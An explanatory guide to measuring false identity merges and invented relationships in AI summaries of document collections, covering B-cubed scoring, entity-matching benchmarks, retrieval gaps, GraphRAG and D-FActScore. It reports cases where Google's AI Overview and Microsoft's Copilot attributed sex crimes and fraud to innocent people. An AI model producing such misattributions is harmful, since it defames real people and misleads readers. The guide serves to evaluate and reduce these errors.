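To use B-cubed measures, the evaluator calculates precision and recall for each mention, then averages each over all mentions. A mention's precision is the share of mentions in its group, including itself, that refer to the same entity. Its recall is the share of that entity's mentions that are in the group.

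Suppose a collection has six mentions of Richard Voss, two of Rita Voss and four of Daniel Orr. The system groups Orr's mentions correctly but puts all eight Voss mentions together. The group of eight contains 28 pairs and Orr's group contains 6, which makes 34. Of these, 15 are pairs of Richard's mentions, 1 is Rita's and 6 are Orr's, so 22 are correct:

pairwise precision = 22/34 ≈ 65%

For B-cubed precision, each of Richard's mentions scores 6/8, each of Rita's 2/8 and each of Orr's 4/4:

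B-cubed precision = (6 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 + 4 × 1) / 12 = 75%

Recall is 100% on both measures, because the system separated nobody from their own mentions. False merges lower precision, and false splits lower recall.

Binette and colleagues use a version of B-cubed that gives each entity equal weight, however often it appears. In this example, the score is (0.75 + 0.25 + 1) / 3, or 67%. The choice of weighting matters more when a system merges someone who appears once into a well-documented person. The second column below has 100 mentions of Richard and one of Rita, and leaves out Orr.

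| Precision | Richard 6, Rita 2, Orr 4 | Richard 100, Rita 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 65% | 98% |
| B-cubed, equal weight per mention | 75% | 98% |
| B-cubed, equal weight per person | 67% | 50% |
| B-cubed, Rita only | 25% | 1% |

In the second column, a system that has erased one of two people scores 98% on the two most familiar measures. A team should therefore report the version that weights each person equally, and break the results down by how often people appear. None of these measures counts the relationships wrongly transferred between Rita and Richard, and these errors can spread well beyond the two of them.

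### A default of "same person"

OpenSanctions is a database that combines sanctions lists, registers of politicians and company records. Its analysts decide which entries from different lists refer to the same person or company. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) turns these decisions into a test with 755,540 labelled pairs from 293 sources. The rule-based matcher OpenSanctions had been using reached an F1 of 91.3%, and the best language model, GPT-4o, reached 99.0%.

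Both figures are inflated. Matches make up 77% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "match" would have an F1 of 87%. A third of the pairs are also matches that the software created automatically. For example, when analysts merge two entries for a politician, the software merges the two records of that politician's term in office. For claims about people, the more useful figure is the share of non-matching pairs that a system wrongly matches, which can be calculated from the published error counts.

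| System | F1 | True matches missed | Non-matches wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 91.3% | 0.5% | 62% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 95.2% | 1.0% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% |

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same F1, but Nano wrongly matched eleven times as many non-matching pairs as Opus. Opus also made fewer false matches than GPT-4o, which had the highest F1, but missed more true ones. These differences are a good reason not to choose a model by F1. The table is also a poor guide to which model to buy, because GPT-5.2 Pro's figures come from only 800 pairs and newer versions of all these models exist.

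The high error rate of the rules is partly deliberate, because OpenSanctions set a low cutoff and had analysts review the suggestions. But the rules could also give a false match a score close to the maximum of 1. They gave 0.98 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name but different national ID numbers, fathers and home towns.

The prompt instructed the language models to look for conflicts instead of similarities and not to treat missing information as evidence of a difference. It ended with "The DEFAULT is POSITIVE unless you find proof of difference." This is reasonable for sanctions data, because the typical entry has five completed fields in which the model could find a conflict, and most of the candidate pairs match.

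The same default is dangerous in a box of letters. Nothing in the collection about Richard, Rita or any Roger Voss conflicts with "R. Voss", so a model following its instructions should match the name to all of them. If a document lists 20 names without other details, each would match every namesake elsewhere in the files. In the worked example, the model would answer "match" for the banker, even though the name and initial left a 27% chance that he was R. Voss.

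A better prompt would allow three answers (same, different and can't tell) and require at least one agreeing detail besides the name before the model may answer "same". The evaluator can test whether a prompt is safe by deleting everything but the names from a set of records and running the prompt again. Most answers should change to "can't tell". Pavani and colleagues added a similar precaution to their matcher by requiring higher scores for records with few completed fields. On the music data, this raised purity, roughly the share of records that belong with the majority of their group, from 77.7% to 86.1%.

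### From a benchmark to a whole collection

On the OpenSanctions pairs, GPT-4o's precision was 98.8%. Suppose a collection yields 10,000 candidate pairs, of which only 100 (1%) are true matches. GPT-4o would find 99 of them. If it also wrongly matched 3.9% of the other 9,900, it would add 386 false matches, and its precision would fall to about 20%. Precision falls for the same reason when few co-mentioned pairs are related.

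The 20% doesn't predict the figure for other collections, because blocking had already removed the easy non-matches from the benchmark. Those that remain tend to share a name, a nationality or a sanctions programme. The false-match rate should be lower than 3.9% in a collection whose candidates include many obviously different people, but it could be much higher if the documents give little beyond names. The only way to find out is to measure the rate on the collection itself, and the obvious method of doing so gives the wrong answer.

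*Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) shows that the obvious way to measure precision can greatly overestimate it. The paper studies PatentsView, a public database that groups US patents by their likely inventor. The obvious method is to pick some inventors, have people identify their patents, and score the system on those patents. In an experiment where the true precision was 52%, this method always gave estimates above 80%, and usually close to 100%.

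The cause is that a false merge takes two people. If a sample contains 100 of 100,000 inventors, the namesake whose patents have been mixed in with a sampled inventor's is almost certainly among the other 99,900. The obvious method ignores every patent outside the sample, so the error disappears. Binette and colleagues keep those outside records in the count. A simple version works as follows:

1. Draw mentions at random from the whole collection.
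2. For each one, look up the group the system put it in and count the other mentions there.
3. Have a person mark which of those refer to the same entity.
4. Have the person search the whole collection for mentions of that entity that the system left out.

Suppose the team draws 200 mentions that the system had grouped with 1,000 others, 880 of them correctly. Pairwise precision is 880/1,000, or 88%. If the searches find 40 correct matches that the system missed, recall is 880/920, or 96%.

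For PatentsView, two staff members independently traced the same 100 inventors. Their results gave precision estimates of 88% and 87% and recall estimates of 95% and 96%. With a sample this small, the true precision could plausibly be from about 81% to 95%. The estimates may also be slightly too high, because the staff started from the system's own groups and assumed these were right unless they found an error.

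In their 2024 paper, Binette and colleagues extended the sample to 400 inventors and looked at the causes of errors. Shared names were a common cause of false merges, even where other information pointed to two different inventors. They also compared inventors whose names suggested Asian or Pacific Islander ancestry with everyone else and found a gap of about five points in F-score. The gap is small given the uncertainty, but the comparison is worth copying because some naming traditions produce many more shared names than others.

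For files about people, a random sample of mentions mostly picks up people who appear often. It will seldom include a stranger whose only mention was wrongly merged with Richard Voss's 100 mentions. A team should therefore draw a second sample from mentions that give little more than a name, and report that sample's error rate separately.

### Famous namesakes and people on no list

Another problem with entity linking is that most people in private correspondence aren't on the reference list, so the correct answer for them is "not in the list". Suppose a collection has 1,000 mentions of people, and only 100 refer to someone on the list. A system links 95 of these correctly and rejects the other 5, but it also links 180 of the 900 unlisted mentions to someone on the list. A test limited to listed people would put its accuracy at 95%, but only 95 of its 275 links, or 35%, are right. The test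 set therefore needs unlisted people in realistic numbers, including some who share a name with someone on the list.

A listed namesake is often famous and therefore mentioned more often. Provatorova and colleagues built ShadowLink (2021), a set of 16,000 short texts, to test whether systems can recognise the less common of two entities with the same name. Every system they tried was considerably less accurate on the less common ones. AmbER (2021), by Chen and colleagues, tests the search step that finds documents before a system answers. Search systems were about twice as likely to return the wrong documents when a question was about the less popular of two namesakes.

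Those systems predate today's chatbots. A current LLM can use far more of the surrounding text, but its training data also contains far more about the famous namesake. The team can test which effect is stronger with a generated collection. They name an invented plumber Isaac Newton, mention his van and invoices, and count how often the system links him to the physicist.

Mistaken identity can also work in the other direction, with a stranger's history attributed to a well-known person. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac, a prize-winning Canadian fiddler, after its leaders read false claims online that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring. The claims came from a Google AI Overview, the AI-written summary that can appear above search results. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled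 over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the summary had blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname, who was apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador.

The published text therefore merged two people. Google did not explain the error in detail, and its spokesperson referred only generally to cases where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context". The software may have treated the two men as one entity from the start, or it may have found articles about both and mixed them up while writing. An evaluator can count a wrong-person error without knowing which happened, but a developer would need to know to fix it.

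The correction was incomplete at first. A search for MacIsaac's name alone no longer produced an AI-written biography, but a search that combined his name with a town connected to the other man still returned a summary calling him "convicted of sexual assault". An evaluator checking a repair should therefore search for the misidentified person's name with the other person's town, employer and offence. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reported that by May 2026, searches for the other man's offences returned a warning about the confusion.

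MacIsaac sued Google for defamation in Ontario in February 2026, seeking at least 1.5 million Canadian dollars. Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that a notice of discontinuance ended the case on July 29. The notice gives no reason, neither side answered questions, and no court ruled on the claims, so the outcome doesn't show whether Google was liable or whether the two sides settled.

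### When "the driver" is two people

Documents also refer to people by role, and the same role can refer to different people. *LINK-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) studied court opinions about human smuggling, in which "the driver" may be a detained defendant in one sentence and a patrol agent in another. A system that treats the two as one person could record that the agent smuggled passengers.

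LINK-KG uses an LLM to work through a document in pieces. It collects names and labels, builds a running table of which label belongs to which name, and then rewrites the text with names in place of the labels. It prompts the LLM to include context in labels, such as "the driver in a truck" and "the driver in a patrol car", so that two drivers aren't confused. It resolves "the defendants" only if the text names all of them.

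Meher and colleagues compared LINK-KG's graphs with GraphRAG's on 16 cases. The share of duplicate nodes fell from 27% to 11% in the shorter cases and from 36% to 18% in the longer ones. Those are large improvements, but duplicates are false splits. The study did not count false merges, and a system that combined every person in a case into one node would have no duplicate people. The results therefore don't show how often LINK-KG assigned "the driver" to the wrong man. Annotators could measure this by marking who each label refers to in the same 16 cases and counting three outcomes: right person, wrong person and unresolved.

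Rewriting the text also makes errors harder to catch. If the rewritten sentence wrongly replaces the opinion's "the driver" with the agent's name, a later check against that sentence will find clear support for the false claim. Any check of quotations should use the original wording.

### Varying the detail

The generated collection described earlier includes 100 pairs of namesakes. The team can write several versions of each pair's documents to show how much information a system needs before it names someone. In the example below, other pages establish that Richard Voss is a banker, Rita Voss is an interpreter and both live in Leeds. The question is who attended a meeting with Lena Marsh.

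| How the meeting record identifies the person | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| "R. Voss" | Can't tell |
| "R. Voss of Leeds" | Can't tell |
| "R. Voss, who interpreted" | Rita |
| "Rita Voss" | Rita |
| "R. Voss", with Richard in a Paris hospital that day | Can't tell, unless the documents rule out any other R. Voss |

The second version tests whether the system mistakes a shared detail for a distinguishing one. The last tests whether it picks the only remaining candidate, even though the real guest may be a Roger Voss whom no other page mentions. For every version, the team should report how often the system names the right person, names the wrong one and answers "can't tell". The team should also reverse the roles in half the pairs, so that a system can't do well by always choosing the person who appears more often.

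The team can use the results to set a rule for the real collection. If the system names the wrong person in 30% of cases when it has only a surname and initial, but in 1% when the occupation also matches, the team can hold back every claim that identifies someone by surname and initial alone. However, one error in 100 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%, so a team that wants to rely on the occupation needs a larger test.

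## Measuring false ties in retrieval and written summaries

A system can extract every relationship correctly and distinguish people who share a name, yet still report a false tie when someone asks how Lena Marsh and Daniel Orr knew each other. The error can arise when the system retrieves passages or when it writes the answer, for example if it treats two people as acquaintances because their names appear on the same list.

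### What a search for two names leaves out

Most systems cut documents into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert the user's question the same way, then give the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, so the model reads very little of the collection. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, tested such a search on news articles cut into 3,197 passages of about 600 tokens each. The model had room for 8,000 tokens, or about 13 passages, which is 0.4% of the collection.

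A search for "Marsh and Orr" favours passages that contain both names. Suppose a club prints the same list of 100 members, including Marsh and Orr, in 12 issues of its newsletter. The search returns 12 passages, and the model treats Marsh and Orr as two people who keep appearing together, without accounting for the fact that those issues put all 4,950 possible pairs of members together equally often. The editor's note explaining that the list includes everyone who pays the fee ranks low because it contains neither name.

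Corrections and identity details go missing for the same reason. Marsh may write "I have never met the man" in a letter that doesn't name Orr, and the staff directory that identifies R. Voss as an interpreter would not normally mention Marsh or Orr.

### Scoring the search

An ordinary retrieval test counts how many supporting passages a search finds. To catch the problem above, a team should list everything a careful reader would need to answer each question, including passages that weaken the apparent tie. This list is easy to make for a generated collection because the team wrote the documents. The results below are invented and cover 100 questions, each of which needs one passage of every kind.

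| Passage needed | Example | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent support | The seating plan with both names | 96 |
| Denial or correction | "I have never met the man" | 58 |
| Identity detail | The directory entry for R. Voss | 41 |
| Context | The note explaining who is on the list | 22 |

This search would score 96% on a test that counted only passages that appear to support a tie. Across all four kinds of passage, it found 217 of 400, or 54%, and it found the complete set for at most 22 questions. The team should also report how many questions had complete sets, because missing one passage that denies a tie is enough to make an answer false.

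A second run shows how many of the invented ties come from the search. The team gives the model the complete set of passages by hand and asks the same questions. If the model invents ties for 18% of unrelated pairs after its own search and for 5% with the complete set, the search accounts for about 13 percentage points, and the rest comes from reading and writing. The team can then try possible fixes, such as searching for each name separately, adding the pages before and after each hit, or including the document's heading. Each also brings in more irrelevant text, which can make answers worse.

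### Where GraphRAG can lose a qualification

Edge and colleagues designed GraphRAG, the graph-building software mentioned earlier, for questions that no small set of passages can answer, such as what a collection's main themes are. An LLM summarizes the graph in layers.

| Step | What the software does | How a qualification can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Cuts documents into overlapping passages | "But he cancelled" lands in the next passage |
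| Extraction | Has an LLM list entities and relationships, with descriptions | A planned dinner becomes a dinner |
| Merging | Joins entities with identical names, summarizes their descriptions and counts repeated relationships as weight | Two people called R. Voss become one, and one denial gets lost among 12 descriptions |
| Grouping | Divides the graph into groups of closely connected entities, then divides those again | A guest list that produced many edges looks like a social circle |
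| Group summaries | Has an LLM describe each group, starting with the best-connected entities, until space runs out | Details about people with few connections go first |
| Answering | Has an LLM draft partial answers, rate their helpfulness from 0 to 100 and combine the best | "The documents establish no relationship" gets a low rating |

By the end, an LLM has rewritten the information at least five times. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extraction is a kind of summarizing and that the resulting relationships may not be explicit in the text. In their illustration, the passage states that Quantum Systems acquired a chipmaker, NeoChip, in 2016 and that NeoChip's shares have now begun trading. The extracted relationship is that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". That is a reasonable guess, but the passage doesn't say whether or when the ownership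 ended.

The published prompt limits extraction to pairs that are "clearly related", which helps. For each pair, the model must then explain the relationship and score its strength. Edge and colleagues also argue that the method handles duplicate entities well because duplicates usually end up in the same group. This helps with false splits but not with false merges, which are more likely when entities are matched by identical names.

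Edge and colleagues did not measure how often GraphRAG invents relationships. They had an LLM judge compare answers to 125 questions about each of two document collections, and it found GraphRAG-style answers more comprehensive than those from ordinary search in 72% to 83% of comparisons. They also counted the factual claims in each answer and found an average of 32 to 34 for GraphRAG, against 25 to 27 for ordinary search. They did not check whether the claims were true, so an invented friendship would have raised the count. They note that comparing fabrication rates would strengthen their analysis.

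To find out where qualifications disappear, a team can plant 100 denials in the documents and look for them after every step. If 95 remain after extraction but only 60 remain after merging, the instructions for combining descriptions need work, and a better extraction model would help little.

### More evidence, worse answers

Graphs can help a system find more of the evidence while making its answers less accurate. *MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary search with several graph systems on medical questions. One graph system, GFM-RAG, found 84.3% of the needed evidence, against 71.8% for ordinary search. But the relevance of what it retrieved was only 38.5%, against 62.9% for ordinary search, and the graph systems' answers were less accurate. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for two other graph systems, with relevance between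 36.9% and 54.6%. The two studies used the same benchmark and give the same relevance figure for ordinary search, so they count as little more than one result. Both papers also introduce a system that competes with the graph systems they tested.

Zhuang and colleagues trace the problem to errors in the graphs. In their example, the sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" becomes a record that he did win it for relativity. Other sentences don't fit the format. Reducing "Rachel reluctantly agreed to go running with Phoebe" to two names and a verb leaves out Rachel's reluctance.

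LinearRAG's solution is to stop extracting relationships. It records only which entities appear in which sentences and passages, uses those links to find relevant passages, and leaves the LLM to read the original wording. This is a great advantage for claims about people, because a link means only that the text mentions the person. It doesn't solve the selection problem, though, because a passage without names still has no links to follow.

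Wu and colleagues keep the relationships but try to clean them up. In a preliminary experiment, they removed the 40% of records with the least frequent relationship types, and accuracy rose from 64.85% to 65.28%. The gain is tiny, but it suggests that many of the records contributed nothing to the answers. Their system therefore uses a record only once its relationship type has appeared often enough. It also looks for records that contradict each other, describe different times, or differ in how specific they are, then consults the source passages to decide which to keep, merge or remove.

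Both steps could do harm in a collection about people. "Denied meeting" may be a rare type of relationship and the most important one in the file. An accusation and a denial contradict each other, but a faithful summary must include both. A team using such a system should test whether the planted denials remain after the cleaning.

### Summaries of several documents

Models often include material that doesn't belong, even when they are given the right documents. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) used news articles and conversations in which earlier researchers had marked each piece of information. They asked five models to list what sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents contained on a particular subtopic. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared every item in the summaries with the marked information. An item that matched nothing counted as a hallucination.

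By that definition, up to 45% of the content in news summaries and up to 75% in conversation summaries was hallucinated. Increasing the number of documents from 2 to 10 changed the hallucination rate by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, but the summaries left out more of the marked information. Hallucinations were more common towards the end of summaries, so a reviewer who checks only the opening sentences will underestimate the rate.

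The researchers examined more than 700 items by hand and found that most errors were off-topic, redundant or too general, so these figures don't measure how often models invent claims. Even a true statement counted as an error if it was about the wrong subtopic. The documents also contained no contradictions, so the test couldn't show whether models leave out denials.

A second experiment is closer to a test for false ties. Belem and colleagues asked models to summarize subtopics that fitted the general theme but that the documents never discussed, and told them to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o about 44%. The lowest rate was 29%, from Llama 3.1 70B on news. All of these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the design is easy to adapt. A team can ask for a summary of "the friendship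 between Marsh and Orr" when the documents mention no friendship, and count how often the system describes one.

As a plausible safeguard, Belem and colleagues told the models to include only information shared by several documents, but the hallucination rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Part of the rise may come from the stricter standard, under which a true statement found in only one document counted as an error.

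### True facts about different people

Checking each fact separately can miss a false biography. FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into short factual statements and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia:

FActScore = supported statements / all statements

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows how checking each statement separately fails for people who share a name. Llama 2 wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that gave the birth date of a swimmer and the death date of an American football figure. Wikipedia supports each statement for one Hanley or the other, so the biography scores 100% even though it combines two people.

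The corrected measure, D-FActScore, adds two steps. It first groups the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group to one real person and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. Suppose a summary reads "R. Voss is a banker from Leeds who interpreted for Orr," but Richard Voss is a banker, Rita Voss is an interpreter, and both live in Leeds. FActScore accepts all three statements. D-FActScore matches the group to Richard and accepts only two of the three, rejecting the one about interpreting, so the summary scores 67%.

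Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. For each name, they gave models five retrieved passages, often about different people, and asked for a biography. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
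| Tulu 2, 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. Llama 2 does better than Tulu 2 on the first measure and worse on the second. It copied more accurately from the passages but nearly always presented the result as one person's life. These models are obsolete, and current ones may separate namesakes much better, but a test based on FActScore wouldn't detect the error if they still merged them.

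An automatic version of D-FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 to group and check the statements, gave Llama 2 a score of 86.4%, so it probably missed some of the mixing. The measure also needs a separate page for each person. Wikipedia has these, but for a box of letters, people would first have to sort out the namesakes in the test documents. Because the score averages over statements, one transferred crime among 20 harmless facts lowers it by only about 5 points, so a team should also report the share of summaries that contain anything belonging to someone else.

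### The reporter and the defendants

A summary can attribute one person's acts to another even when the two don't share a name. In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered trials for years, entered his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot falsely described him as a child abuser and a fraudster, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). The crimes were those of defendants whose trials he had covered.

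Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer writing in Nieman Lab, attributes the error to word associations. Bernklau's name appeared on many articles about abuse, violence and fraud, so those words became the most likely to follow it. This is plausible, but Thorne had to assume that the articles were in the training data. Copilot can also search the web, so it may have misread articles it retrieved.

In heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot's answer begins with "a 54-year-old man" and then inserts Bernklau's name. German newspapers usually withhold the names of defendants, so his byline may have been the only full name on the page.

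A team can test for this error by generating court reports that name their reporter, then asking the system who that reporter is. Half the reports should name the defendant and half should not, to show whether omitting the name makes the error more likely. The team can run the same test with judges, lawyers and interpreters, since heise online warns that others who work close to defendants could face the same problem.

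The first repair did not solve the problem, as in the case of the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. The false claims disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but they returned a few days later. Microsoft eventually gave Copilot a fixed reply to questions about the case, which protects Bernklau but not other reporters.

### Scoring a summary claim by claim

To score a finished summary, a reviewer can work through it in four steps:

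1. **Split it into relational claims.** Any qualification stays with its claim. "A neighbour alleges that Marsh visited Orr" must not become "Marsh visited Orr".
2. **Decide whom each claim is about.** What counts is the person a reader would understand, whatever the system's internal records contain.
3. **Find the evidence.** The reviewer searches the whole collection, for contradictions as well as support.
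4. **Judge the strength.** The reviewer decides which of the nine levels the evidence supports, then compares it with the level of the claim. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the summary chooses the first level.

An AI summary might read, "Lena Marsh, a longtime associate of Daniel Orr, visited his house in 2014. Orr met Lund in Geneva, where Richard Voss interpreted for them."

| Claim | Evidence in the collection | Verdict |
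|---|---|---|
| Marsh was a longtime associate of Orr | Orr's letter: "I met Marsh once, at a trade fair." | Strength raised |
| Marsh visited Orr's house in 2014 | A neighbour's allegation and Marsh's denial | Allegation reported as fact, denial dropped |
| Orr met Lund in Geneva | Minutes of the meeting | Supported |
| Richard Voss interpreted for them | The same minutes: "Interpreter: R. Voss", who is Rita | Wrong person |

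Only one of the four claims is correct, although the collection contains a passage that seems to support each of the others.

The reviewer should also record whether the passages the model received supported each claim. If the search returned only the neighbour's allegation, the model still should have called it an allegation, but it couldn't have reported the denial. A reviewer who checked the summary only against the retrieved passages would not see that the search had missed the denial.

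This takes time, so most teams will want an LLM to do some of the checking. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that simply asking an LLM to judge was competitive with specialised detectors on long retrieved documents, but all of them left considerable room for improvement. Any error rate based on an LLM's judgments therefore needs correcting against a sample that people have checked.

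### Matching subjects, verbs and objects

Comparing grammatical structures takes fewer resources. The relation measure by Katwe and colleagues uses software to reduce sentences to subject, verb and object, so "Orr hired Pike" becomes (orr, hire, pike). It extracts these triples from the documents, a human-written reference summary and the generated summary, then combines six measures of how the three sets overlap.

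The combined score suits claims about people badly. It counts a relationship as fabricated only if it is missing from both the documents and the reference summary, so a friendship that the human writer invented does no harm to a system that repeats it. It also penalises true relationships that the human writer left out. A simpler quantity is more useful here:

overlap precision = triples in both the summary and the documents / triples in the summary

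Suppose the documents contain these sentences: "Orr hired Pike. Marsh phoned Orr. Orr met the tenant of 14 Mill Lane. Lund rented 14 Mill Lane. Pike denies that Marsh sued Orr." The summary reads: "Orr hired Pike. Marsh rang Orr. Orr met Lund. Marsh sued Orr." Assume the dates show that Lund was the tenant at the time of the meeting.

| Triple in the summary | Closest triple in the documents | Match? | Supported? |
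|---|---|---|---|
| (orr, hire, pike) | (orr, hire, pike) | Yes | Yes |
| (marsh, ring, orr) | (marsh, phone, orr) | No | Yes |
| (orr, meet, lund) | (orr, meet, tenant) | No | Yes |
| (marsh, sue, orr) | (marsh, sue, orr) | Yes | No |

Overlap precision is 50%, but the true precision is 75%. Worse, the measure is wrong about three of the four claims: it rejects two true ones, a paraphrase and an inference from two documents, and accepts the only false one. The method handles simple negation, since "Marsh did not sue Orr" becomes (marsh, not_sue, orr). But when "denies" is in one clause and "sued" is in the next, the second clause still produces an ordinary triple.

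The method can also attribute an act to the wrong person. When the subject of a sentence is a vague word on its list, the method replaces that word with the first person, organisation or place named in the sentence. If "man" is on the list, "Marsh reported that the man had robbed a bank" becomes (marsh, rob, bank), which is essentially what happened to Bernklau.

Katwe and colleagues' own results suggest that paraphrase is a serious problem. They scored human-written summaries as if a model had produced them. On two sets of short news summaries, an F1 based on this precision was only 0.29, even though recall was perfect by construction, so well under half of the relationships that people wrote could have matched one in the article. Some of those summaries may add facts, but F1 was 0.75 on a third set, whose summaries stay closer to the articles.

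A newer version in *CHI* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) treats two triples as the same if software rates their meanings as at least 0.85 similar, where 1 means identical. That should help match "rang" with "phoned", but it may also match "Orr sued Marsh" with "Marsh sued Orr", so a team should test reversed and negated pairs before relying on the cutoff. The full CHI score, which also covers names and numbers, correlated at 0.66 with human ratings when the researchers averaged results for each of 16 summarization systems. The score can help rank systems, but a ranking doesn't show which claims are false.

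In *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a more promising approach by attaching qualifiers to relationships in the graph they use for checking. For claims about people, those qualifiers would need to include who made an allegation and who denied it.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

Testing a checker requires summaries with known errors, and the quickest way to make these is to insert the errors deliberately. *LongNovel* (2026) does this for fiction. Its test set has 600 summaries of Chinese and English novels or groups of chapters. Half of the summaries are faithful, and the source texts are about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. One of its eight error types is misreported or invented relationships between characters.

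Some of the errors occurred naturally in summaries that models wrote. Two other models assessed these summaries, and a third made the final decision. To make the other 156 of the 300 false summaries, models inserted particular types of error into correct human summaries.

The main score averages the share of faithful summaries a checker accepts and the share of false ones it catches, so guessing gives 50%. On the longest texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83%, GPT-5.2 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%, though newer versions of these models exist. Each figure could be off by 7 to 9 points because there were only 100 summaries at that length.

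A checker can score well and still miss false relationships, because it gets credit for catching a faulty summary if it notices any error in it, and some types of error are much easier to notice than others. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of numerical errors but only 36% of errors in the order of events. Relationship errors were also rare, with just 14 in the 204 summaries that two people rechecked.

Long texts are difficult to check. In one summary, a character called Su Qin kneels at his master's grave for three thousand years. In the source, the narrator of an earlier chapter does this, and Su Qin appears only later. A checker that compares the summary sentence with nearby passages could miss that it confuses the two characters.

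Checking a summary in small pieces can also lead a model to reject faithful summaries. On texts of 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 98% of faithful summaries when it read everything at once, but only 16% when it checked them piece by piece, because one false alarm was enough to reject a whole summary. GPT-5.2's results hardly changed. A team that checks claims separately should therefore report the verdict on each claim instead of passing or failing the whole summary.

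Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. For example, one summary of *Sense and Sensibility* was rewritten to attach Elinor to Robert Ferrars instead of Edward, which contradicts the novel. A natural false tie is more often a claim that the documents neither support nor contradict. A summary might call Marsh and Orr friends when no page states whether they were. A checker that looks only for contradictions would catch the first error and miss the second.

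The training results in *LongNovel* are consistent with this worry. On the shortest texts, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 57% without extra training and 58% after training on the natural examples. Adding the inserted examples raised its score to 77%. *LongNovel* treats the gain as evidence that the inserted examples are good training material. But about half of the false summaries in the test were also inserted, so the model may have learned to recognise the marks of rewriting. Having more training data may also have helped.

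Scoring the two kinds of error separately would show which explanation is right. A team that tests its checker on altered claims should also score it separately on natural errors that reviewers have found in its own system's output. The team can also make the inserted errors more realistic by copying mistakes that systems make, such as changing only "spoke at the same session" to "met at the session".

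## Calculating how errors build up across stages

A team that tests each stage separately gets several error rates, but a person named in a summary is exposed to errors from every stage. Calculating the combined risk involves multiplication, but it is harder to know when multiplication gives the wrong answer.

### One claim, four chances to fail

The claim "Rita Voss met Daniel Orr" is right only if the system identifies both people, reads the relationship correctly and keeps it intact in the summary. Suppose each identity is right 95% of the time, the relationship 80% and the summary 95%. If the errors are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all four are right is:

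0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 69%

Errors are seldom independent, but for a single claim this matters less than one might expect. If no claim contained two errors, the error rates would add up to 35%, leaving 65% of claims right. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the less common errors would all fall on claims whose relationship was already wrong, and 80% of claims would be right. The true figure must be between 65% and 80%.

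Shared causes have a bigger effect on which claims are wrong. Suppose one page in ten is badly scanned, and the errors are independent within each kind of page:

| Pages | Each identity right | Relationship right | Summary right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (90%) | 97% | 84% | 97% | 77% |
| Badly scanned (10%) | 77% | 44% | 77% | 20% |
| All | 95% | 80% | 95% | 71% |

The average has changed by only two points, but anyone who applies it to a claim from a bad scan will trust that claim far too much.

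Common surnames concentrate errors in the same way. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (Kim and Diesner, 2015) evaluates matching scientific authors by surname and first initial. In biology, people with Asian surnames were 17% of authors but 62% of those the method misidentified. A team should therefore do the multiplication separately for common and rare names, as well as for good and bad scans.

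Multiplying the rates does not require assuming that the stages are independent if each rate is measured on cases that the earlier stages got right. The extraction tests that supplied the correct identities nearly meet this condition, but they also include the hard cases in which the system would have misidentified someone, so their error rates may be slightly too high for this purpose.

### Fifty documents

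Suppose that Marsh and Lund, who are unrelated, appear together in many documents, and that the system invents a tie in 2% of the co-mentions it reads. Over *n* independent co-mentions, the chance of at least one invented tie is 1 − 0.98^*n*. For 50 co-mentions, that is 63.6%.

Reporting a tie only when at least two documents support it lowers the chance of a false tie from 63.6% to 26.4%, which is still high. The difference is the chance that exactly one document produces a false tie, which is 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49, or 37.2%.

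The remedy works even less well when the documents are copies. The table assumes that the system reads identical copies identically.

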